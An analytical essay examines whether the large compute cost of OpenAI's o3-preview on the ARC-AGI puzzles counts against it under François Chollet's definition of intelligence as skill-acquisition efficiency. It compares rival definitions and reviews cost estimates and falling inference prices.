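# Chollet's efficiency criterion of intelligence and the compute cost of o3 on ARC-AGI

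## Chollet's definition of intelligence and the puzzles that test it

François Chollet, an artificial intelligence researcher, holds that a system is intelligent to the extent that it acquires new skills efficiently. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% and 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test Chollet designed. The higher score cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. In ARC Prize's announcement of the result, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough, noted the steep cost and denied that o3 was AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the general abilities of a human being). The dispute is over whether a system that needs so much computation is less intelligent by Chollet's standard or merely expensive at the prices of the time.

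### Skill and where it comes from

Chollet (2019) proposed the definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, while working at Google, and argued against a common practice in his field. Researchers would pick a task that seems to require intelligence in people, build a machine that beat the best human players, and count the win as progress towards general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but in Chollet's account, researchers learned from it only how to build a chess machine. The practice relies on an inference that holds for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with some general ability that could also be used to learn many other things.

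This inference fails for machines because their developers can supply the skill by other means. They can build knowledge of the task into the system beforehand, which Chollet calls priors, or train it on more examples of the task, which he calls experience. He argues that with unlimited priors or experience, developers can give a system as much skill as they like, which hides how well it copes with anything new. His extreme example is a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each, and responds to a new situation with the action for the most similar stored one. Given enough data, the table would play any video game well, but it would be no better at generalizing than it was at the start. OpenAI Five is a more realistic example. It learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, but within days of OpenAI opening it to the public,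 players below champion level found strategies that reliably defeated it.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the generalization difficulty of the tasks. Generalization difficulty is how far the situations in the test differ from those the system learned from. He offers this as a useful definition for guiding research, not as the one true definition.

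### The formula

The formal version separates two things that ordinary talk about AI runs together. An *intelligent system* goes through a training phase on a task, in which it receives situations and feedback, and it produces a *skill program*, a frozen procedure for that task. An evaluation phase then tries the skill program on new situations. In the case of a neural network that learns a game, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. In a lighter notation than Chollet's, with most of the subscripts left off, the intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is:

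$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}} \Big[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \Big]$$

From the outside in, the symbols mean the following.

- $Avg$ is the average over every task $T$ in the scope, the range of tasks on which one wants to judge the system.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill at which one regards task $T$ as solved, and $\omega_T$ is the value one places on solving it. Both are the evaluator's choices.
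- $C$ is a curriculum, one particular sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training. The sum runs over those curricula after which the system reaches the threshold, and $p_C$ is the probability of each. A system that gets there only some of the time loses part of the sum.
- $GD$ is the generalization difficulty of the task for this system after this curriculum.
- $P$ stands for the system's priors about the task, and $E$ for the experience it takes in during the curriculum.

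A second version of the formula replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

Chollet measures difficulty, priors and experience in one unit, algorithmic complexity. The complexity $H(s)$ of a string of symbols $s$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed computer, and $H(s|r)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $s$ when it has $r$ to work from. Since a program is itself a string, one can ask how much of a solution some other thing already contains. Let $Sol$ be the shortest program that solves the task to the required level, and $S_0$ the system before training. The priors are then

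$$P = 1 - \frac{H(Sol \mid S_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

which is the share of the solution that the system holds at the outset, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Knowledge that has no bearing on the task adds next to nothing.

Chollet measures experience by adding up how much the new data at each training step could reduce the system's uncertainty about the solution, then dividing the total by $H(Sol)$. Repeated data counts against a system only if the system needs the repetition. If one system learns in ten steps what another learns in a hundred, the first has ten steps of experience and the second has a hundred.

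Generalization difficulty has a similar form:

$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid Train, S_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

Here $Train$ is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in the training situations. Chollet describes the ratio as the fraction of the solution "explained" by that program and the initial system, but the formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained, and the rest of his argument depends on the formula's version. He gives an example with labelled points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is False and 0.15 is True. One of the shortest rules that fit is "True if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is True. A longer program that stores both old points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The formula gives a system credit for handling cases like this, where the shortest program that fits the training data fails on new data.

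### A worked example

Suppose two systems attempt the same task, with invented numbers. Both always reach the threshold, each by one curriculum, so $p_C$ is 1. $\omega_T$ and $\theta_T$ are also 1, and the generalization difficulty is 0.5. System A starts with priors of 0.02 and takes in experience of 0.08. System B needs ten times as much of each, 0.2 and 0.8.

$$I_A = \frac{0.5}{0.02+0.08} = 5 \qquad\qquad I_B = \frac{0.5}{0.2+0.8} = 0.5$$

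A and B have the same skill, but A is ten times as intelligent. Assuming equal difficulty favors B, if anything, because difficulty depends on the system's initial state, so a system with more of the solution built in will tend to have a smaller numerator too.

The formula counts information and has no term for computation, energy or money. If each attempt at the task costs B 100 dollars in computing and the price of chips halves, the attempt will cost 50 dollars, but B's priors will still be 0.2, its experience 0.8 and its score 0.5. Similarly, A could work through a million candidate programs before answering, and its score would stay at 5 as long as it took in no further data from the task. The unit of measurement also leaves out running time, because $H$ is the length of a program and a short program may run for a very long time.

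Chollet left these out knowingly. He writes that he considered only information efficiency because he believed it the most actionable and relevant angle for research at the time, and that others are possible. He lists five that one could build into the definition, for instance as a regularization term (a penalty added to a formula to discourage something):

- the computation that a skill program uses, where data is plentiful but running the program is expensive
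- the computation that the intelligent system uses to produce the skill program
- time
- energy
- the risk that a system runs while it gathers experience

He expected these to matter "in specialized AI application contexts" and encouraged others to write definitions that include them. He added that information efficiency is often a proxy for energy and risk efficiency, but he did not say this about computation, and his list does not include money.

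A critic who holds o3's computation against it can thus appeal to an extension that Chollet foresaw, but not to the formula he wrote. The critic would need to specify which extension. Chollet's example of an intelligent system for his own puzzles is a program that studies a puzzle and outputs a procedure for solving it. If o3 does something similar while it runs, then much of the computation its users pay for as inference, the running of an already trained model, counts in his terms as learning. Readers may easily assume that "efficiency" already includes computation, as the logician Yuri Gurevich did in a friendly commentary. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) lists using less compute among the aspects of skill-acquisition efficiency.

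### Why the definition needs a stand-in

Nobody can calculate the score of a real system because it depends on algorithmic complexity, which is uncomputable. No procedure finds the length of the shortest program for every string. The length of any program that prints a string is an upper bound on the string's complexity, but there is no general way to tell whether a shorter program exists. Gurevich points out that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of the true value.

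Gurevich's second objection is to the ratios. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and theorists usually accept this because changing the language shifts the result by no more than a constant. But adding a constant to both parts of a fraction can change its value greatly. Gurevich imagines a task whose generalization difficulty is 1 divided by 100, and a second language in which every complexity is larger by a million. The difficulty becomes 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, so it rises from almost none to nearly the maximum, though the task is the same. Gurevich grants that one can fix a single language, but the choice then has to be justified. He concludes that the mathematics serves Chollet as inspiration and not as a literal foundation. That seems right, and it doesn't undermine the verbal definition, but it means that any actual figure for a system's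 intelligence has to come from a substitute measure.

Chollet thought it was generally impractical to quantify priors in full. He advised comparing only systems that start from similar knowledge, and stating what knowledge a test assumes.

### The puzzles

Following that advice, he built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids (3.3 pairs on average), and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and must draw the output from scratch, including choosing its height and width. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, with ten possible colours. In one task, a diagonal line grows across the grid and bounces off a red obstacle. In another, the answer is the object that appears most often. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the original rules allowed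 three tries. Chollet reported that for every task, at least one of three people with high IQs, working separately, had solved it.

To hold priors steady, the puzzles draw only on what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, a small stock of assumptions that human beings have from birth or acquire very early. There are four kinds:

- objects hold together, persist and act on each other by contact
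- some things pursue goals
- small quantities can be counted, compared and added
- shapes have symmetry, position, an inside and an outside

The puzzles contain no language, arrows or pictures of real things. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the current statement of the tests' rationale, explains that written English would penalize any machine without long training on text and any person who did not know the language.

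ARC-AGI controls for experience by making every task unique, so that practice on one should not give away the next, and by providing only a few fixed demonstrations for each task. Chollet also withheld part of the evaluation set from the public so that developers could not solve the puzzles themselves and build the answers into their programs. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the test's successor, the organizers added 100 "semi-private" tasks in mid-2024 to test closed commercial models. The o3 scores of 75.7% and 87.5% come from that set.

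These precautions limit the knowledge a puzzle requires, but not the knowledge a test-taker has. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. A language model trained on a large part of the world's text has far more than Core Knowledge, and nobody knows how much of it helps with coloured grids. The score also measures skill, as the share of tasks solved, and the test accounts for efficiency only by limiting what the test-taker sees. Chollet admitted several such weaknesses, including that he had no measure of how much generalization each task demands and that the all-or-nothing marking was too coarse. He thought it might be better to let the test-taker ask for more examples and to count how much feedback it needed before it solved the task reliably. The later ARC-AGI-3, which counts moves, comes closer to this idea. ARC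 Prize began reporting cost per task with o3, adopting it as "an initial proxy for efficiency".

### Two rival definitions

Whether limited resources belong in a definition of intelligence at all was an old argument by then. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

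$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ the set of all computable environments with a bounded total reward, $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ the reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ the algorithmic complexity of that environment, so that simple environments weigh more than complicated ones. This too is uncomputable.

Legg and Hutter considered adding a limit on resources to their definition of intelligence and judged it "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent is already subject to them and the definition need not mention them. If they are not, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they add, no one would think it more intelligent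 than the person because its brain was smaller. They do not mind if an agent is "absurdly inefficient", even if it is just a gigantic table of ready-made answers, provided that it succeeds widely. They consider computational efficiency a worthwhile but separate goal. On this definition, the cost of running o3 would not count against its intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's measure is closer to Chollet's on this point than it looks. They note that it favours agents that learn quickly from data, so both formulas reward economy with data, and both ignore computation. Chollet objects to the scope of their measure. He denies that a single absolute scale for all possible intelligences makes sense, because every intelligence, including the human one, is adapted to some range of problems. For example, people easily find near-shortest routes through a small number of points, but do worse than a very crude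 rule when the goal is the longest route. He argues that a human frame of reference is necessary because human tasks are the only range that researchers can currently assess in a meaningful way. He also objects to leaving priors uncontrolled. For him, the table of ready-made answers would be the purest case of skill that comes from built-in knowledge rather than intelligence.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, takes the opposite view on resources. His *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". This means that the system must manage a roughly constant capacity, that new tasks may arrive at any moment and answers lose value with delay, and that tasks may be about anything. Against Legg and Hutter, he observes that every intelligence test he knows of has an open or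 implied time limit, and that people do not usually regard trying every possibility and picking the best as intelligent problem-solving. He does not call their definition wrong, but thinks it is aimed at a different problem.

That restraint follows from a view Wang takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that a proposed definition of a loose everyday concept can be more or less satisfactory but not true or false. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies the same standards to six candidate definitions, including learning efficiency, and favours one based on prediction. So there is no neutral definition by which to decide whether computation counts.

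Wang's definition is the most favourable of the three to a critic of o3's cost, but even it does not treat cost as a measure of intelligence. Wang cares whether a system manages its own limited capacity when it cannot consider everything. The testers, at OpenAI's direction, chose in advance how many attempts o3 would make at each puzzle. A follower of Wang could object to that arrangement whether the attempts cost thousands of dollars or a few cents.

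## What o3 scored, what it cost, and what Chollet concluded

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested o3-preview, an early version of o3, on the 100 semi-private tasks and on 400 public ones. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the model at two settings, one with 6 samples (complete attempts) per task and the other with 1,024.

On the semi-private tasks, the 6-sample run scored 75.7%. It used 33.5 million tokens (a token is a unit of text about as long as a short word) and took 1.3 minutes per task. The 1,024-sample run scored 87.5%, used 5.7 billion tokens and took 13.8 minutes per task. For comparison, ARC Prize (2025) later reported that its human panel averaged 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, though on public tasks.

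Dividing the tokens by the number of tasks and samples gives the length of one attempt:

$$\frac{33.5 \text{ million}}{100 \times 6} \approx 55{,}800 \qquad\qquad \frac{5.7 \text{ billion}}{100 \times 1{,}024} \approx 55{,}700$$

Both runs thus used about 56,000 tokens per sample. The larger run used its extra compute to make more attempts rather than to reason at greater length. Using about 170 times as much compute roughly halved the error rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. That is a gain of about 1.6 percentage points for each doubling of compute, and about 480 million extra tokens for each additional point. The error rate also roughly halved on the public tasks, from 17.2% to 8.5%, but the samples were shorter, at about 46,000 tokens in the small run and 23,000 in the large one. The reason for that difference is unclear.

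Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, estimated that the large run produced 137 pages of text per attempt and about 43 million words per puzzle, nearly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, for puzzles that his ten-year-old could solve in about four minutes (Ord, 2025). He had already argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that exponentially rising costs are characteristic of brute force. He did not conclude that o3 was brute force, since refined methods sometimes have exponential costs too. But other researchers got a similar curve by simply running models up to thousands of times and keeping the best answer, so the shape of the curve can't show whether o3 was brute force.

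### A search, or the same attempt repeated

Chollet describes earlier language models as stores of small programs absorbed from human writing. Given a prompt, the model retrieves one of these programs and applies it, which fails when a puzzle needs a program that is not in the store. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 5%. Chollet suggested that o3 instead assembles a new program for each puzzle by searching through possible chains of thought (written, step-by-step reasoning), presumably with a second model to judge which ones look promising. The search would have to explore and abandon a huge number of paths, which would explain why o3 used tens of millions of tokens per task. He said this account of o3 was speculation.

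In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert rejected the idea that o3 used tree search. He thought o3 was a language model, trained further by reinforcement learning, that wrote one long chain of thought per sample. The final answer would then be the most common one among the samples. The token counts support Lambert's account of the difference between the two runs, because the samples were equally long in both. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* also lists o3-preview's sample setting as an example of running chains of thought in parallel and combining the results. Some search may still have happened inside each sample, but it would account for only 56,000 tokens, and the rest of the bill came from repeating the process 1,024 times.

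Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks that were new to it. He did not attribute its scores to brute force, and wrote that no amount of extra computing would have got GPT-4 to the same level. But he had reservations about o3's method. Its programs are written in ordinary language, so the system can't run them on the puzzle to check whether they work. Another model has to evaluate them, and its evaluations may be wrong when the material is unfamiliar. He also thought that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled.

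That dependence on human material bears more directly on his 2019 definition than the token count does, because the definition penalizes prior knowledge. For the same reason, it matters that OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set (300 of 400 puzzles), according to the post. This was allowed, since the training set exists to teach the basic knowledge that the test puzzles require. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, and OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell how much that training raised the score.

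### Three prices for the same runs

OpenAI was not yet selling o3 in December 2024, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost. It has since revised the estimate twice, each time using the price of a different OpenAI model, with no change to o3's tokens or answers.

| Date of estimate | Model whose price ARC Prize borrowed | Dollars per million tokens | Dollars per task, 6 samples | Dollars per task, 1,024 samples |
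|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 60 | 20 | about 3,000 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | 600 | 200 | possibly 30,000 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | 80 | 26 | 4,560 |

The early figures for the large run are rough. ARC Prize gave no cost for it in its first results table, saying that OpenAI had not settled the price. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, explained the tenfold increase in a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana republished. He believed o1-pro was closer to o3 in how much computing it used per answer, but he called its price a proxy too.

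Ord wrote that the change left him less impressed with o3-preview. He had thought it might have broken away from the trend of the o1 models, with better scores for the money, but on the revised chart it was barely above that trend. The 1,024-sample run was no longer on the chart, which he attributed to a cost limit of $10,000. The December 2025 estimate moves the 6-sample run most of the way back to its original position.

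One row of the table in ARC Prize's post seems not to have been updated in the latest revision. It lists the 6-sample run on the 400 public tasks at 66,772 dollars, or 167 dollars per task. This is the March 2025 price, ten times the 6,677 dollars ARC Prize originally published. At 80 dollars per million tokens, the run's 111 million tokens cost 8,880 dollars, or about 22 dollars per task. The row makes a public task look six times as expensive as a semi-private one, even though the public task used fewer tokens.

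### Why Chollet denied that o3 was AGI

In his post, Chollet said that every reported result must include its cost, because developers can now choose how much computing to use on a test. He called cost "a solid starting point" for measuring efficiency but left open which measure would be best. He concluded that o3 was not yet economical, because ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve a task, and that person would use a few cents' worth of energy. He expected the ratio of performance to cost to improve "quite dramatically" over the following months and years, and advised readers to plan for systems that compete with human work fairly soon.

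Chollet's stated reasons for denying that o3 was AGI do not depend on what it cost to run. First, o3 failed some very easy tasks. Even with 1,024 samples, it missed about 9% of the public puzzles, including one in which the solver has to draw lines between single blue squares and turn blue every rectangle that a line crosses. Second, early data suggested that o3 might score under 30% on the upcoming ARC-AGI-2 even with high compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. Both reasons rest on a criterion he gives in the same passage, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

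ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. ARC Prize estimated from partial results that o3-preview would score about 4% at the low-compute setting, and perhaps 15 to 20% with thousands of dollars of computing per task. The forecast of human scores was too high for ordinary people. At least two people solved each task, but the average test-taker scored 60%.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports the model's results. The released model has settings for how much it reasons before answering.

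- At low effort it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2, where it cost 1.22 dollars per task.
- At medium effort it scored 53% and 2.9%, at 2.52 dollars per ARC-AGI-2 task.
- At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. ARC Prize left this run off the leaderboard because the tasks that came back first tended to be the easier ones.

By June, ARC Prize had a full result for o3 at high effort. It scored 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1, at 50 cents per task, and 6.5% on ARC-AGI-2. The o3-pro model scored slightly lower on both tests and cost more than eight times as much.

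These scores agree with Chollet's forecast, but they are weak evidence about the system he was writing about. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, had less computing available for each answer, and had not been trained directly on ARC-AGI data. It was also smaller, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. Because several things changed at once, nobody can say how much of the drop from 75.7% came from the reduced computing. Low scores on ARC-AGI-2 also stopped being typical of AI. In early 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, reported a top score of 84.6%.

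### From the definition to dollars

Three months after the o3 post, ARC Prize tied cost to the meaning of intelligence. In the announcement of ARC-AGI-2, under the heading "Intelligence Is Not Just Capability", it called the efficiency with which a system's abilities "are acquired and deployed" a "crucial, defining component". It added that brute-force search could solve the puzzles given unlimited time and resources, but that this would not be true intelligence. ARC Prize used cost as its first measure of efficiency because cost was the easiest to compare between people and machines. The text accompanying its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* likewise calls the relation between cost per task and performance a key measure of efficiency, and describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources".

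The word "deployed" adds the cost of using a skill once it has been learned, one of the additions Chollet left to others in 2019. The foundation has since widened the definition in its own documents. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the third test, lists computing among the resources that an intelligent system uses sparingly, though the test itself counts moves.

So there is an argument from the definition to o3's bill, even if Chollet's December post does not make it. Intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, cost per task measures that efficiency, and o3-preview's cost per task was enormous, so o3-preview was not very intelligent whatever it scored. The weak point is the claim that cost per task measures the right kind of efficiency. The cost is a product of three numbers:

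$$\text{cost per task} = \text{samples} \times \text{tokens per sample} \times \text{price per token}$$

For the 6-sample run this is 6 × 55,800 × 0.00008 dollars, or about 26.80 dollars.

The number of samples was set before the test. At the latest price, one sample costs about $4.50, slightly less than the $5 for a person, but ARC Prize did not test the model with one sample, so its score at that price is unknown. A critic might reply that Chollet's formula penalizes o3, because taking 1,024 samples means reading the same demonstrations 1,024 times, and the formula penalizes a learner that needs its data repeated. This is the strongest argument that the original formula captures o3's heavy use of compute, but it depends on treating the samples as successive steps of one learner. If the whole batch is the system, it received the demonstrations once and there is no penalty. Even on the critic's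 reading, the formula would count the repetitions but not their cost.

Tokens per sample come closer to what the critic wants to measure, which is the work a system does between seeing the demonstrations and giving an answer. Chollet's 2019 scheme supports counting this work as learning, because it places any real test in the training phase, with the feedback left blank. A critic who adds computation to the definition can then fairly object to using 57 million tokens on one small puzzle. Arithmetic operations or energy would be the natural unit for this objection, because a token from a large model takes more computation than a token from a small one. Interconnects described ARC Prize's dollar figures as a proxy for the number of operations.

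The price per token depends partly on things unrelated to learning, such as the cost of chips, the skill of the engineers who run them and the seller's profit margin. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded that in June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of the released o3 by 80%, from 40 dollars to 8 per million tokens of output. An OpenAI employee credited engineers who had made the model cheaper to run. The next day, Willison (2025) quoted another employee, Ted Sanders, as saying that the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) were the same, and that OpenAI had not stored them at lower precision to save money. The price therefore fell without any change in the model's ability to learn.

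The human cost figure has the same defect. ARC Prize lists its human panel at $17 per task, which reflects a fee of $115 to $150 for attending plus $5 for each task solved. It believes the true figure is closer to $2 to $5. Depending on the figure used, the 6-sample run cost between one and a half and thirteen times as much as a person. This range comes from how people are paid to attend a test and is unrelated to how well they learn.

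A more serious problem for the argument is that cost per task covers only the running of a finished model. It leaves out everything that went into the model beforehand, including the text of the internet, the experts' chains of thought, and the 300 training puzzles. Chollet's definition was meant to count these against a system. His lookup table, the extreme case of skill without intelligence, would cost almost nothing per task and so look very efficient on the leaderboard. A system that started with very little knowledge and worked everything out by long computation would look inefficient there but do well by the definition. Developers can also lower the cost per task by raising the priors, since more training on similar puzzles should leave less to work out during the test.

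A better reason to publish the cost is that, under any definition of intelligence, a score on such a test means little unless one knows the budget behind it. ARC Prize points out that developers can "buy" accuracy with more computing, and o3-preview's two runs are a clear example. Chollet mentions that plain enumeration of candidate programs could reach up to 50% on ARC-AGI-1 years earlier.

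## The reply that inference costs are falling

One reply to the argument from o3's cost is that the cost was temporary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this point about o3-preview. As Mordi reported on the site Aigazine, a newer model had nearly matched one of o3-preview's ARC-AGI-1 scores at apparently a three-hundredth of the cost. Altman called such a fall in one year "nuts" and said he had consistently underestimated how quickly the price of intelligence drops. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field, makes the reply more generally. It describes a hypothetical case in which the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model can do so only for $50,000. If the fastest price declines continue, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. Chollet also forecast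 a steep fall in the same post that reported o3's cost.

The strongest form of the reply is that the price of running a model depends on when it is run, so it is not evidence of the model's limits. If costs fall tenfold a year, o3-preview's 1,024-sample run, which cost $4,560 per task, would cost $4.56 per task in three years, just under the $5 that ARC Prize could pay a person. If the high cost had shown that o3-preview was not intelligent, the same model, giving the same answers, would become intelligent towards the end of 2027. That is absurd, so the high cost cannot have shown that o3-preview was not intelligent.

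Nearly all the evidence for falling costs comes from successive systems that reach the same score. This matters for this version of the reply, which is about a single system getting cheaper.

### The record on ARC-AGI-1

Here is what it has cost to match or approach o3-preview on the semi-private tasks.

| System | When | Score | Dollars per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | 26 |
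| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | 4,560 |
| GPT-5.1, high effort | late 2025 | 72.8% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, extra-high effort | December 2025 | 90.5% | 11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | by early 2026 | 84.7% | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 93.0% | 1.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 2026 | 88.0% | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, maximum effort | July 2026 | 89.0% | 0.02 |

The GPT-5.1 figures are Mordi's, and Willison quoted ARC Prize's announcement of the GPT-5.2 Pro result. Vahdati and colleagues list the results for Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.6, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives those for Opus 4.8. The last row comes from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It scored slightly higher than o3-preview's large run at about one 230,000th of the estimated cost. (Two cents is a rounded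 figure, so the real ratio could be anywhere from about 180,000 to 300,000.)

At two cents, DeepSeek's model also costs 1/250 as much as a person paid $5. Vahdati and colleagues use a lower human cost of 30 to 60 cents, for one or two minutes' work at median wages, and conclude that AI systems cost 10 to 100 times as much as people for comparable performance. That is true of GPT-5.2 Pro, but Gemini 3 Flash, at 17 cents in their cost table, was already below the human range, and DeepSeek's model costs at most a fifteenth as much as a person. Chollet's complaint that o3 was not yet economical no longer applies to these puzzles at either human price.

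Developers had years to prepare for ARC-AGI-1, so the newer test, ARC-AGI-2, is a useful check. In June 2025 the released o3 scored 6.5% on it at high effort, and ARC Prize put the cost at 83 cents per task. DeepSeek's model scored 61.4%, about the same as the average human test-taker, for four cents per task.

### Two headlines, two price lists

The most widely quoted ratios are less reliable than the prices of the newer models, because they depend on the stand-in prices that ARC Prize used for o3-preview. The 300-fold figure that impressed Altman comes from dividing $200, the March 2025 estimate for o3-preview, by GPT-5.1's 67 cents. By December 2025, when ARC Prize announced a "~390X efficiency improvement" for GPT-5.2 Pro, it had switched to the lower price of o3-pro, so the two ratios use different price lists. The table gives both ratios under all three price lists.

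| Estimate of o3-preview's price | 6 samples | Fall to GPT-5.1 | 1,024 samples | Fall to GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $20 | 30-fold | about $3,000 | 260-fold |
| March 2025 | $200 | 300-fold | possibly $30,000 | 2,600-fold |
| December 2025 | $26 | 40-fold | $4,560 | 390-fold |

The paper *ARC-AGI-2* put the large run at $20,000, which would make the second fall about 1,700-fold. On the current estimate, the improvement Altman put at 300-fold was about 40-fold. That is still a very large fall for one year, but a ratio given to two significant figures mostly reflects ARC Prize's choice of a stand-in.

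### How fast prices fall in general

Studies of other benchmarks avoid this problem, since they use models with published prices. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarize Epoch AI's latest measurement. Epoch's researchers found the lowest price of reaching a given score at different dates over three years, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than in games (7- to 10-fold). In the most striking example, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, cost 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could reach the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

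The price of reaching a given score falls more slowly over time. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached and 4.7-fold a year two years later. But price is an imperfect guide to what the computation costs. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up, so some of the early drop may be a shrinking profit margin. Nils Lehr, a reader, raised the opposite possibility in a comment, that AI companies are using investors' money to sell at a loss.

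Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They took the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark, multiplied it by the lowest market price for those tokens on a given date between April 2024 and November 2025, and fitted the equation

$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, \mathrm{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2 t$$

where $t$ is time and the logit, $\ln\frac{Y}{1-Y}$ for a score $Y$ between 0 and 1, stretches out differences near the two ends of the scale. The coefficient $\beta_2$ then gives the rate at which the price changes when the score stays the same. In their main analysis they kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems. For a benchmark of software repairs they estimated 4.7-fold,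 from so few models that the data are compatible with no fall at all.

To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with open-weight models only. Any company can run these, so competition should keep their prices near cost. They then divided by the improvement in hardware, on an outside estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing drops 30% a year. They call what remains algorithmic progress. If one takes the gap between all models and open ones as the effect of margins, the result for GPQA Diamond breaks down as follows:

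$$5.3 \approx \underbrace{1.15}_{\text{margins}} \times \underbrace{1.43}_{\text{hardware}} \times \underbrace{3.2}_{\text{algorithms}}$$

For the mathematics problems, the same division gives 2.5 for margins, 1.43 for hardware and 3.3 for algorithms. The figure of 3.2 has a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8 and depends on looking only at the best-value models. Across all open models in the sample, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score did not fall after adjusting for hardware.

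Cheaper chips and lower profit margins would reduce the price of running the same model, o3-preview, by a factor of between 1.65 and 3.6 a year on these figures. At that rate, the large run would take roughly 5 to 14 years to reach $5 per task, rather than three. The wait might well be shorter, because "algorithms" here includes better software for running an existing model, and OpenAI's engineers helped to cut the price of the released o3 by 80% in one step. But much of the tenfold fall comes from replacing the model with another one, which may differ from o3-preview in the respects that matter under Chollet's definition.

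Economists of AI also use the word "efficiency" for falling inference costs, which can cause confusion with Chollet's criterion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates of efficiency progress and gives half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' 3.2-fold figure because it considers inference efficiency the ideal measure. That is reasonable for measuring how much computing a fixed task needs, but Chollet's criterion concerns how much knowledge and data a system needs to learn a new task.

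### Ord's lasting burden

Toby Ord, who estimated o3-preview's output, has argued that the cost of inference will persist. Epoch AI's reply to him summarizes his reasoning. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers. In Ord's view, this helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer chains of thought, so users must pay for the longer chains to get the benefit. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it incurs the cost of inference with every use.

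Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. On OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so a developer would need 100 × 100, or 10,000, times the training to match the gain from 100 times the inference.

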